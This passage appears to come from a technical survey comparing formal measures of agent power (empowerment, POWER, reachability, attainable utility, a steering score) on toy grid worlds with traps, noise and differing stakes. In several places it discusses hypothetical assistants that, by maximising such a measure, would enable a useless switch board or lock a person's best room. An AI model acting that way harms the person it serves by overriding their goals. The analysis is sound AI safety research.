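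As the second part of that update shows, process empowerment also counts the influence of chance events that the agent merely sees along the way, a weakness they acknowledge. Suppose someone disconnects the switch and wires the light to the coin, so that the light comes on after heads whatever the agent does. The coin still predicts the light perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit. Directed information is 0, as it should be for an agent without influence.

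They describe a purer version, in which the policies may still react to what the agent sees but the information term contains only the actions. They don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it, and even with one, the purer version would fail on the original coin and switch. When the information term leaves out the coin, switch positions and lights look almost unrelated. Even the policy that maximises their mutual information gets only about 0.12 bits, although the agent can produce whichever light it wants. Directed information gives the right answer in both cases because it treats the coin as background knowledge and doesn't count it as one of the agent's actions.

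Experiments with process empowerment show how much an open-loop calculation can miss. In one, an agent stands on the left side of a small grid, and a bridge three cells long leads over water to a large open area on the right. Wind can blow the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water is final. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest open-loop empowerment never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, and an agent that follows it crosses. Averaged over the grid, the two measures are equal without wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

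In another grid, an agent has fixed instructions to keep moving right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle blocks its way. On some moves it instead follows empowerment, calculated over a short horizon. Without noise, both open-loop empowerment and process empowerment steer it around the obstacle. When a random move replaces the intended one at least 20 per cent of the time, only process empowerment still does.

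These small demonstrations were built to bring out the difference. They also change two things at once, since process empowerment lets the agent react and counts chance events along the path. On a windy grid, the agent's second-to-last position strongly predicts its last one even if its controls do nothing. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect predictability rather than control, and only a comparison with directed information on the same grids would separate the two. The behaviour on the bridge is better evidence than the size of the gap, because crossing safely requires the agent to look.

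Chance also causes a problem when an agent has to learn its empowerment from experience. One variant of *Variational Intrinsic Control* uses implicit options, meaning the agent doesn't get a separate label for each policy. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness in the environment biases the reward this variant learns from, so training settles on less than the maximum empowerment. Giving the agent a model of the environment's transition probabilities reduced the bias. A low learned value in a noisy environment can therefore reflect this bias as well as the agent's situation.

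### Noisy sensors

An agent uses its sensors to learn its situation before acting and to observe the result afterward. Poor sensors before acting reduce what the agent can achieve, as with the misread coin. Errors in observing the result don't change the world, but they lower empowerment in its original form, which measures the agent's influence on its own sensor readings.

Suppose a switch works perfectly but the agent's light sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The agent still controls the light, so reachability is 2, and average attainable utility is 0.667 if the goals concern the light itself. Sensor-based empowerment is 0.531 bits. It would be the same if the sensor were perfect and the switch failed 10 per cent of the time, so this value alone isn't enough to tell which part is faulty. If both are faulty at that rate, the reading is wrong 18 per cent of the time and empowerment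 falls to 0.32 bits.

Sensor noise can also reverse a ranking. A switch that fails 5 per cent of the time, paired with a perfect sensor, has 0.71 bits of sensor-based empowerment. This is more than the perfect switch has with the faulty sensor, even though the perfect switch gives more control over the light. Empowerment over the state of the world gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the perfect switch and 0.71 bits for the unreliable one.

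Klyubin and his co-authors had good reason to count only what the agent perceives. They wanted a quantity that an organism or robot could calculate from its own experience and use to guide its behaviour, and it can't learn from effects it never notices. The restriction is harder to defend when empowerment is used as a measure of power. Someone who posts a letter that will decide a stranger's fate, and never hears what became of it, has a great deal of influence over that stranger but gains no sensor-based empowerment from it.

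*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) gives an efficient method for calculating the sensor-based quantity, the capacity between a control signal and a system's later outputs, when the system is linear, noisy and changes continuously. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a single push with variance P, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The capacity is then ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²). If P is fifteen times σ², the capacity is 2 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the sensor noise raises it to 2.97 bits, even though the agent can do no more to the system than before.

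In continuous worlds, empowerment needs some noise to be informative. Jung and colleagues note that without noise, different actions usually lead to at least slightly different states, so every action counts as fully distinct and empowerment takes its maximum value almost everywhere. They therefore added a little random noise to their simulated systems, which they interpret as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. Whoever sets the noise level decides how far apart two results must be to count as different. Reachability requires a similar decision about how close counts as arriving, because an agent in a noisy continuous world has no chance of hitting an exact point.

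## How does each measure treat irreversible actions and traps?

Suppose four hub cells are all next to one another, and a one-way door leads from one of them, the door cell, into a room with no exit. The room has eight cells, also all next to one another. The agent can stay put in any cell. From the door cell, it can reach all twelve cells, but after going through the door, it can never return to the four hub cells.

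In one step, the agent can reach five cells from the door cell (the four hub cells and the cell just behind the door) and eight from anywhere in the room. One-step empowerment therefore ranks the room higher, but two-step empowerment ranks the door cell higher. POWER under independent uniform goals shows the same reversal as the agent becomes more far-sighted. A very short-sighted agent cares only about the next step, so its POWER is the expected reward of the best of five cells at the door cell and the best of eight in the room. A very far-sighted agent cares only about where it settles, so it compares the best of all twelve hub and room cells with the best of the eight room cells.

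| Measure | Door cell | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | 2.32 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment, two steps | 3.58 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER, discount rate near 0 | 0.833 | 0.889 |
| POWER, discount rate near 1 | 0.923 | 0.889 |
| Discounted reachability | 1 + 4γ + 7γ² | 1 + 7γ |

Discounted reachability is higher for the door cell when the discount factor γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43, because 7γ² then exceeds 3γ. All three measures can therefore rank walking into the trap above or below staying out of it, depending on the time horizon.

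The horizon also determines what an agent does if it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment. Over one step, an ordinary hub cell has 2 bits, the door cell 2.32 and the room 3, so the agent walks to the door and goes through it. Over two steps, the figures are 2.32, 3.58 and 3, so it walks to the door and stops there. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment depends only on a state's local future. Empowerment still produced nearly the same behavior as the optimal policy in a low-dimensional control task where they could calculate both. A short horizon can therefore be good enough, but the agent may miss a trap just beyond it.

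A very long horizon can also be a problem, because it can hide differences between states. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent can reach every cell from every other within 100 steps, so its 100-step empowerment is the same everywhere. They consider this meaningless as a guide to where to go. With a one-way door, empowerment over three or more steps still differs between the two sides. It is 3.58 bits in every hub cell and 3 bits in every room cell.

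The other two measures behave similarly. As Krakovna and colleagues note, undiscounted reachability penalizes only irreversible steps, whereas discounted reachability also penalizes reversible ones. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At a discount rate of 0.99, the POWER of two hub cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01. This limit doesn't apply across the one-way door, where the gap approaches 0.034.

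### One discount rate for all three

It's unfair to compare one-step empowerment with the POWER of a patient agent, so it helps to give every measure the same discount rate. Ji and colleagues' version of empowerment already allows this because it uses a random stopping time, with the process continuing after each step with probability γ. In their grid worlds with a two-way doorway, the choice of γ changes which cells score highest. When γ is 0.5, the peaks can lie in the middle of each side, while at 0.95 they follow the doorway.

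With this version, the door cell in the one-way example overtakes the room at a discount rate of 2/log₂ 7, or about 0.71. For POWER under independent uniform goals, it does so at about 0.84.

| Measure | The door cell ranks higher above |
|---|---|
| Discounted reachability | 0.43 |
| POWER, indicator goals | 0.43 |
| Empowerment with a random stopping time | 0.71 |
| POWER, independent uniform goals | 0.84 |

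So a common discount rate removes much of the disagreement, but not all. At 0.6, for example, reachability is higher at the door cell, while the other two measures are higher in the room (for POWER, only under independent uniform goals). The door cell offers four more cells but takes one step longer to reach most of the room. Under reachability, twelve cells are worth 50% more than eight, which easily makes up for the delay. Under independent uniform goals, the best of twelve random cells is only slightly better than the best of eight, so the extra cells make up for the delay only if the agent is more patient.

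*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) adds up the empowerment over one step, two steps and so on to the end of an episode, with each extra step multiplying the weight by λ. The ranking of states can still depend on λ and the length of the episode, although the paper presents the sum as a way to avoid tailoring the horizon to the environment. In the one-way example, the room scores higher than the door cell at every λ if the episode lasts two steps. The door cell scores higher when λ is above 0.69 in a three-step episode, or above 0.54 in a very long one.

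### States with nothing left to choose

If the closed room shrinks to a single cell, it becomes a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) applies this idea to mortality, since a dead animal or a wrecked robot has no working sensors or actuators. The paper treats a terminal state as the extreme case both in how hard it is to go back and in how narrow the range of remaining futures is. The eight-cell room is extreme only in how hard it is to go back.

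Empowerment is 0 bits and POWER under independent uniform goals is ½, as in the hall with a single door. Neither value changes with the horizon or the discount rate.

Turner and colleagues compare a terminal state with two states structured like the benches beside the cold and warm lakes. From the cold bench, the agent's next step is to the better of the bench and the water, for an average reward of ⅔. On the following step, it stays on the bench if the bench is better and has to return there if the water is better, for an average reward of ½. The average rewards keep alternating between ⅔ and ½, which gives the formula in the table.

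| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 | End-state empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | ½ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Cold lake | (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 1 bit |
| Warm lake | ⅔ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 bit |

The ranking is the same at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, but it depends on the goals. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that the terminal state has the highest POWER if being in it is the agent's only possible goal. Their result about "most" reshuffled goal distributions applies to each neighbouring pair in the table, but the two comparisons may hold for different distributions.

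It's odd to say that an agent with no choices has half the maximum power, and such a score fails the requirement in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that a measure track steering and not luck. The ½ comes from the scale of the rewards. If they ranged from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, a terminal state would score 0 and the warm lake ⅓. With equally weighted indicator goals in a world of thirteen cells, a terminal state would score 1/13. Changing the scale doesn't change the ranking, so the objection matters less for comparing the power of two states than for saying how much power an agent has left.

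Capability-based power has a milder form of the problem. Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as a set of states and require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps the score from falling below 0 bits. In a terminal state, the score is the logarithm of the number of goals satisfied there, so an agent with no choices still has 2 bits of power if the state satisfies four goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement, so a dead end where no goal can be attained scores minus infinity.

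The measures also differ in how much an agent loses by entering a terminal state. An agent with n dependable doors loses log₂ n bits of empowerment, which grows without limit as n increases, but always less than ½ in POWER. This affects how much risk the agent should accept in exchange for more options. The table gives the highest chance of ending up in a terminal state that an agent maximising the expected score would accept.

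| Possible gain | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment | POWER, independent uniform goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 doors to 1,024 | 99.9% | 90% | 67% |
| From 1,024 doors to 2,048 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |

Few people would accept a 90 per cent chance of death to go from two options to a thousand. Maximising POWER leads to more caution in both rows, and much more when the agent already has many options.

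### Equal empowerment, unequal control over the path

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that empowerment can mismeasure an agent's control over its future. One of their objections is that the horizon is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent's discount rate. In some worlds, empowerment doesn't converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms but must return to the hall on the next step. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because it ends in a room of its choice, and 0 over an even number, because it ends back in the hall. POWER, by contrast, converges to 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

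This complaint applies to fixed-horizon empowerment, not to empowerment in general. With Ji and colleagues' random stopping time, the hall's empowerment is γ/(1 + γ) bits, which is 0.47 at a discount rate of 0.9 and approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. This version still requires choosing a discount rate, but so does POWER.

The appendix also describes two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens on the way. In a simple version with two houses, the agent first goes through the kitchen or the library and then settles in the garden or the cellar. In the divided house, the kitchen leads only to the garden and the library only to the cellar. In the open house, each room leads to both. In either house, the agent could be in exactly two places after any number of steps, so end-state empowerment is always 1 bit. But an agent that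 wants to go through the kitchen and end up in the cellar can do so only in the open house.

POWER under independent uniform goals is ⅔ in the open house. In the divided house it is 0.617 at a discount rate of 0.5 and 0.651 at 0.9. The gap closes as the rate approaches 1 because a very patient agent hardly cares which room it passes through, so the counterexample matters only for less patient agents.

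Measuring empowerment over the whole path removes the problem, because the divided house then allows two paths (1 bit) and the open house four (2 bits). *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) had already extended empowerment to the directed information from sequences of actions to sequences of states, with a recursive formula for calculating it. Turner and his co-authors also suggest a path-based version, but still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because it is defined through optimal value. That is a reason to prefer POWER, but it doesn't provide a counterexample to path-based empowerment. Turner repeats the comparison in his thesis and says that POWER "seems better" than empowerment.

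The one-way door is a counterexample. There is no noise, so whole-path empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different paths. From a room cell, the agent has eight choices at every step, which gives 3 bits per step. From the door cell, it has five choices at first and gets eight only after it enters the room.

| Steps | Paths from the door cell | Paths from a room cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
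| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 64 | 1.36 bits |
| 3 | 140 | 512 | 1.87 bits |

The difference keeps growing and approaches 2.68 bits, so the room ranks higher at every horizon. Most paths from the door cell eventually enter the room, so an agent that starts outside only loses time. Entering the room also cuts the agent off from four cells permanently, but this loss never outweighs the delay. Counting whole paths therefore fixes the example of the two houses, but the measure can no longer detect this trap.

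Turner and colleagues' exact suggestion works slightly better. They would count only the paths produced by stationary policies, under which an agent always does the same thing in the same cell. There are 95,950 different endless paths of this kind from the door cell and 95,901 from the room, so the door cell scores only 0.0007 bits higher.

Whole-path empowerment also grows with the horizon wherever the agent can keep making distinguishable moves. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a board of seven switches gives a person 9 bits over three steps and 3 more for each further step, although the switches don't help with any of the person's goals. A terminal state adds nothing, because it stays the same whatever the agent does. Whole-path empowerment therefore reflects a complete loss of choice, but it can stay high after a loss that leaves the agent many distinguishable moves.

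### Doors that sometimes open and floors that sometimes give way

When outcomes are random, an action can be partly reversible. Suppose the closed room has an exit, and each attempt to open it has a one-in-ten chance of working. An agent that can keep trying will eventually get out. If a failed attempt jams the lock for good, the agent has only a one-in-ten chance of getting out.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes between weakly and strongly reversible actions. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its result, some policy can end in the original state. It is strongly reversible if, whatever its result, some policy can end only in the original state and that state stays reachable throughout. Entering the room is strongly reversible with the stubborn lock but only weakly reversible with the one that jams. Neither definition depends on how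 long the return takes or how likely it is.

Discounted reachability depends on both the chance that the lock opens and whether the agent can try again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of the cell just outside the exit from the cell just inside is 0.47 if the agent can keep trying and 0.09 if it can't. Without discounting, the figures are 1 and 0.1. For a very patient agent, POWER is 0.923 in the room with the stubborn lock, which the agent can keep trying, and 0.892 in the room with the lock that jams after a failed attempt. The value of 0.923 is the same as at the door cell outside, and it wouldn't change if the stubborn lock opened only once in a million attempts.

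An agent often runs a small risk of falling into a trap by accident. Suppose an open area has eight cells, all next to one another, and on every step the floor has a 1 per cent chance of giving way and dropping the agent into a terminal state. For comparison, a separate safe room has two cells, and the agent can never leave it.

Each measure handles the risk differently:

- **End-state empowerment** is 3 × 0.99ⁿ bits in the open area after n steps. It starts close to 3 bits, falls below the safe room's 1 bit after 110 steps, and is close to 0 after a thousand.
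- **Whole-path empowerment** adds 3 bits for each step the agent can expect to survive. It approaches 297 bits in the open area. The safe room gains 1 bit per step and is ahead from 280 steps on.
- **POWER** under independent uniform goals is 0.853 in the open area at a discount rate of 0.9, and 0.535 at 0.999. The safe room has ⅔ throughout, so it ranks higher when the discount rate is above 0.992.
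- **Undiscounted reachability** is 8.93 in the open area and 2 in the safe room. Without the risk, it would be 8 in the open area.

A long horizon makes an agent avoid the closed room at the one-way door, but here it makes the agent prefer a closed room. An agent that looks further ahead favors whatever will still be available in the long run, which can mean choosing confinement over freedom.

In the limit, at a discount rate of 1, POWER depends only on the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. If the floor can give way, the terminal state's share is 100 per cent, so nothing that happens before the trap affects POWER. It is ½ whether the agent can expect to survive for a hundred steps or a million, and whether it has two cells to choose from or a thousand. End-state empowerment has the same defect, with a limit of 0. Whole-path empowerment does reflect the time before the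 trap, and a tenfold drop in the risk, to 0.1 per cent, raises its limit from 297 to 2,997 bits.

Reachability errs in the opposite direction. Only the first arrival at a cell counts, so the risk lowers the reachability of each of the other seven cells only from 1 to 0.99. The agent is also certain to reach the terminal state, which counts as an extra destination. A hole in the floor therefore raises the agent's score, unless whoever does the calculation excludes the terminal state.

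### When no action can be undone

Nothing in the physical world returns to exactly the state it was in. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* gives taking the lid off a glass jar as an example of an easily reversible action. One can put the lid back on, but by then the air has moved and time has passed. If a state describes the world completely, then opening the jar is irreversible, just as smashing it is.

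A count of exact reachable states is of little use for identifying irreversible actions. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and two actions at each, and no two histories lead to the same state. It can reach 2,047 states, including the present one. After its next action it can reach 1,023, whichever action it takes. The count therefore falls by the same amount whether the agent looks out of the window or breaks a vase.

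A world can lack recurring states simply because of how its states are described. Adding a clock to the description guarantees that no state ever recurs, even if the agent can do exactly what it could before. In the one-way example, the door cell still overtakes the room in reachability at a discount rate of 3/7 after a clock is added, and end-state empowerment doesn't change. But if the description includes a complete record of the agent's path, every path leads to a different state. End-state empowerment then becomes whole-path empowerment, and the room ranks higher at every horizon. Summed reachability over any fixed number of steps also favors the room.

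Random goals over exact states don't solve the problem. If each cell gets a new, independent reward at every moment, a patient agent does best by going where it has the most choice at each step. The POWER of the door cell and that of the room then both approach 8/9, so losing the hub no longer matters. A goal can reflect a lasting loss only if it counts many different states as equally good, as "the vase is intact" does.

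For simplicity, Heitzig and Potham assume that no state ever recurs, so every action is irreversible. Their measure defines goals as sets of states, so an agent can still attain the same goal at many different times and by many different routes. With the two goals "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken", an exponent of 2 and a discount rate of 0.9, the agent's power while the vase is intact is log₂(1 + 0.9²) = 0.86 bits, because one goal already holds and the other is one step away. Opening a jar leaves this unchanged, but breaking the vase reduces it to 0. Attainable utility gives a similar result if its reward functions depend on the vase and not on the position of every air molecule.

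## Can bits of control tell how much is at stake?

A reliable light switch and a reliable dam gate each have two positions, so each gives its operator 1 bit of empowerment and two reachable outcomes. But the switch only controls whether a corridor is lit, while the gate controls whether a valley floods.

Average attainable utility can reflect this difference if the goals do. Suppose each position of the light has a random reward between 0 and 1, and each position of the gate has one between 0 and 100, all independent and uniform. An operator without a choice gets ½ from the light or 50 from the gate on average. An operator with a choice gets the better of two random rewards, which averages two thirds of the maximum. The gain from being able to choose is therefore

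Light switch: 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Dam gate: 200/3 − 50 = 100/6

The gain from choosing between two such rewards is always half the average difference between them, so it grows in proportion to their spread.

The stakes can affect the gain from choosing more than the number of options or their reliability does. A lighting panel with 1,024 settings has 10 bits of empowerment, but if each setting's reward lies between 0 and 1, the gain from choosing stays below ½. A dam gate that does the opposite of what the operator selects 45 per cent of the time has only 0.007 bits, but its gain is 1.67, ten times that of the perfect light switch.

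An agent that operates both devices has 2 bits of empowerment and loses 1 bit whichever device it gives up. If it cares only about empowerment, it has no reason to keep the gate rather than the switch. If the two rewards are additive, giving up the switch lowers its attainable utility by 1/6, while giving up the gate lowers it by 100/6.

Other measures that leave out rewards have the same limitation. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman measures an AI adviser's power by total variation, the largest change the adviser can make to the probability of any event. He acknowledges that a small change and a catastrophic one can have the same total variation. He keeps the measure because it gives an upper bound on how much value a person can lose under any reward function with values between 0 and 1.

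### The need for a common scale

The factor of 100 comes from the goals, not from the formula for attainable utility. The switch and the gate tie again with independent uniform goals that have the same range for every state, or with equally weighted indicator goals.

Relative stakes have a clear meaning within a single goal. If an agent is indifferent between a guarantee of getting the light it wants and a 1 per cent chance of getting the gate position it wants, the gate matters 100 times as much to it as the light.

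An agent's behavior doesn't show how much is at stake in one goal compared with another, because rescaling a goal's rewards doesn't change how an agent pursues it. Suppose an operator controls a light switch and a gate, and is equally likely to be a reader, who cares only about the light, or a farmer, who cares only about the gate. If both goals have rewards from 0 to 1, the switch and the gate add equally to average attainable utility. If the farmer's rewards range from 0 to 100 instead, the gate adds 100 times as much as the switch. If the reader's rewards then range from 0 to 1,000, the switch adds ten times as much as the gate.

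Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, argue that no account of overall power can avoid judging how significant outcomes are. One person has more power than another if they can bring about more significant outcomes, and the natural way to assess significance is by the effects on the interests of everyone affected. Attainable utility usually considers only the agent's own goals. By that standard, controlling the gate adds nothing to the power of a dam keeper who doesn't care about the valley, although the people downstream would call the keeper powerful.

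Even with rewards added, empowerment needs a separate scale to measure how much is at stake. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani count only the bits an agent can have while its average value for a given goal stays above a threshold. If one door is worth 1, another is worth 0 and the threshold is 0.9, the agent must take the better door at least nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits. Multiplying both values and the threshold by 100 still gives 0.47 bits. They write that the number of options with large value counts, "not the value itself".

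One way to make an agent act on both reward and bits of control is to multiply the expected reward by a weight and add it to the bits. In one grid world, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. The agent stopped at the entrance with a weight of 0.03, stopped one cell inside at 0.04, and reached the goal at 0.17. The weight converts reward into bits, so it has to change whenever the units of reward change.

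### A board that helps with no goal

Empowerment can also rank a useless set of controls above a useful one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an assistant robot that decides which of a person's controls work. The person starts in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The robot can enable either the doors or the board of seven on-off switches mentioned earlier, but not both. The switches don't help with any of the person's goals.

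With the board enabled, at each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait. That makes eight choices per step and 8³ = 512 paths over three steps, or 9 bits. With the doors enabled, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay out of them all, but can't leave a room after entering it. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore enable the board and prevent the person from entering any room.

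The result also holds if we count end states instead of whole paths. After three steps on the board, any combination of up to three switches can be on, which makes 64 possible end states. The doors allow five, the hub and the four rooms.

| Measure over three steps | Board enabled | Doors enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-path empowerment (bits) | 9 | 3.70 |
| End-state empowerment (bits) | 6 | 2.32 |
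| Reachable end states | 64 | 5 |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform goals over end states | 0.985 | 0.833 |
| Average attainable utility, the four room goals | 0 | 1 |

The table also shows that attainable utility doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to decide which differences matter. If every combination of switches gets its own random reward, attainable utility also ranks the board above the doors. Only goals about the rooms reverse the order. Empowerment depends on a similar choice. It would reverse the order too if the state description recorded the person's location but not the switches, since the board would then have 0 bits and the doors 2.32.

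Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments often resemble the board, because people could influence far more things than they care about. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. In their construction, whole-path empowerment is higher for the board whenever it has more switches than there are goals. The gap grows without limit as one adds switches or steps.

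They extend this warning to assistants trained to increase a person's influence without inferring what the person wants, including those Myers and colleagues tested in Overcooked. But those assistants maximised effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. A person who keeps trying the disabled doors has no influence, so effective empowerment is 0 with the board enabled. It rises only if the person starts playing with the switches. A person who picks randomly among the eight choices has 3 bits of influence over the next state but gets no closer to a room.

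### Controls that do the wrong thing

A measure of influence can also stay high when every action has the wrong result. In the earlier example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person attains each of two goals 90 per cent of the time. Rewiring the interface so that pursuing each goal produces the other reduces this rate to zero, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the rewiring can identify the goal as often as before.

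The same happens with any number of equally likely goals. Mutual information depends on how the distributions of results differ, so rewiring leaves it unchanged, because it only changes which distribution belongs to which goal. If pursuing one goal never attained another by accident before the rewiring, success drops to zero for every goal that now has a different distribution. A high goal revelation therefore can't guarantee any particular rate of success.

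The proof depends on the person's behavior staying the same. But a person who finds out about the rewiring loses nothing, as with the switch that does the opposite of its label, because they can pursue each goal by doing what they used to do for the other. Empowerment, reachability and attainable utility all stay the same, since the person has the same possible results to choose from. Among the measures in the example, only those based on what the person would actually do for each goal reflect the harm. These include capability-based power, if it uses a model of a person who hasn't noticed the change.

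How much harm the rewiring does therefore depends on how soon the person can learn from it. On a keyboard with 26 scrambled letter keys that work dependably, pressing 25 of them is enough to learn the whole layout, so someone who types every day for a year loses little. If someone swaps the "open" and "close" labels on a dam gate, the operator may discover the swap only after flooding the valley. A person who never sees the results of their actions can't relearn the controls at all.

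Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who noticed that scrambling the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. To fix this, Reddy and colleagues added a term for how closely the user's commands depend on the current situation, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. This works only if confusion makes the commands noisier, which it wouldn't for a person who confidently presses the wrong key every time.

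Relabelling does no harm to a robot that invents its own skills. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, for example, it doesn't matter which number each learned policy has, because the numbers had no meaning before training. But a person's goals already have a meaning, so an assistant has to match each one to the right result.

### Luck and steering

Attainable utility has the opposite fault, because it can be high for an agent that has no influence. For example, the hall whose only door leads to the treasury has an average attainable utility of 0.9, although an agent there gets the same result whatever it does. A hall with doors to two ordinary rooms, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, averages only 0.667.

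Oberman rejects POWER partly because it fails his requirement that a measure track steering rather than luck. A state that gives a large reward regardless of the agent's actions has high POWER, even though the agent has no way to steer.

Political theorists have long made a similar distinction. In his 1980 essay "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", Brian Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted by Lukes and Haglund). Decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. Luck and decisiveness together make up success, your overall chance of getting what you want. For an indicator goal in a one-step world, attainable utility equals this overall chance when the agent acts as well as it can.

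A committee of three that decides by majority shows how success and influence can differ. Suppose each of the other two members independently has some probability of agreeing with you, and "not trying" means letting a coin toss decide your vote.

| Chance that each colleague agrees with you | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 99% |

If you have one of three votes and your colleagues are like-minded, you nearly always get your way, but your own vote decides the outcome less often. Barry didn't equate power with decisiveness, because decisiveness also depends on what other people want. For him, a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome. By that measure, your power is the same whether or not your colleagues are like-minded, because you have one vote in three either way.

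Oberman measures human power as the value a person can guarantee whatever an AI adviser says. In one of his examples, the adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, so the person gets the full reward of 1 in every round. If they follow the advice 60 per cent of the time, they can guarantee only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on the adviser continuing to recommend what they would have chosen.

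### Subtracting luck

One reply to the objection that attainable utility rewards luck is that the problem disappears if every state's reward has the same distribution. An agent without a choice then scores the same everywhere (½ with independent uniform goals), so differences in POWER can come only from the agent's choices. The treasury scored higher because its rewards came from a better distribution than those of ordinary rooms.

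But giving every state the same reward distribution also makes the dam gate count the same as the light switch. To keep the difference in stakes, states need only have the same average reward. If the light's positions are worth between 49.5 and 50.5 and the gate's between 0 and 100, an agent without a choice gets 50 on average in either case. Being able to choose still adds an average of 1/6 for the light and 100/6 for the gate.

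The other reply works for any goal distribution. From attainable utility, one subtracts what the agent could get if it had to choose its policy before learning its goal:

Steering(s) = average over R of AU(s; R) − AU(s; average R)

Here "average R" is the reward function that gives each state its average reward over all goals. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the best policy for average R is also the best one to choose before knowing the goal. Decision theorists would call the difference the expected value of learning the goal before acting. It can't be negative, because an agent that knows its goal can still follow the policy it would have chosen without knowing.

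The next table applies the formula to several one-step examples. The cupboard is worth a random amount between 0 and 0.2.

| Options | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Best choice before the goal is known | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two ordinary rooms | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Dam gate | 1 | 66.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Treasury and one cupboard | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
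| Two ordinary rooms and one always worth 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The subtraction gives the treasury hall a score of zero and still distinguishes the dam gate from the light switch. It also gives zero to a hall with doors to both the treasury and a cupboard, because the agent would choose the treasury under every goal. This second zero is harder to accept, because an agent that would end up in the cupboard if it did nothing gains 0.8 on average by acting. Barry's comparison with not trying would count this gain as decisiveness. The answer therefore depends on what one subtracts. The formula above measures how much it matters that the agent can adapt its choice to its goal, not how much it matters that the agent can choose at all.

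The last row shows a more serious problem, which is that steering, unlike attainable utility, can fall when an agent gains an option. Adding a door to a room that is always worth 1 raises attainable utility from 0.667 to 1 but lowers steering from 0.167 to 0. An assistant told to maximise a person's steering would have a reason to lock the best room. Steering can't fall in this way when all states have the same average reward, because the amount subtracted is then the same everywhere and steering ranks states as POWER does.

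Whether luck should count also depends on what the measure is for. The designers of a factory robot may only want to know whether they can still get good results after correcting its goal, so it doesn't matter to them how much of the remaining value comes from luck. But a person worried about losing control to a helpful machine needs to know how much of that value comes from luck.

Some theorists doubt that luck and power can be separated so neatly. Keith Dowding argues that some groups are "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Owners of capital are his main example. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defends this idea against Barry's criticism. Lukes and Haglund object that investors can constrain governments through ordinary business decisions, without trying to influence politics. They add that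 an advantage can look like luck at one moment even though earlier uses of power created it.

The subtraction depends on timing in the same way. Suppose an agent in a hall with eight ordinary rooms picks the best one and can never leave it. Steering is 0.39 in the hall and 0 in the room, where the agent's reward no longer depends on its actions. If we measure only in the room, we count all of that reward as luck, even though the agent got it by choosing the room.

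## How much depends on which goals are counted?

Under independent uniform goals and a discount rate of 0.9, POWER is 0.50 in a terminal state, 0.59 on the bench beside the cold lake and 0.67 on the bench beside the warm one. The order reverses if the agent instead has one of three indicator goals: to be in the terminal state (probability 0.6), on the cold bench (0.3) or on the warm bench (0.1). The agent can stay in any of these places but can't get from one to another, so POWER is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Other probabilities can produce any other order. In the extreme case that Turner and colleagues mention, the agent's only possible goal is to be in the terminal state, which then has the maximum POWER of 1.

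If one state dominates another, meaning it is at least as good for every goal, it never ranks lower under any goal distribution. But if neither state dominates the other, each is better for at least one goal, so either can rank higher depending on the distribution.

### What "most" means

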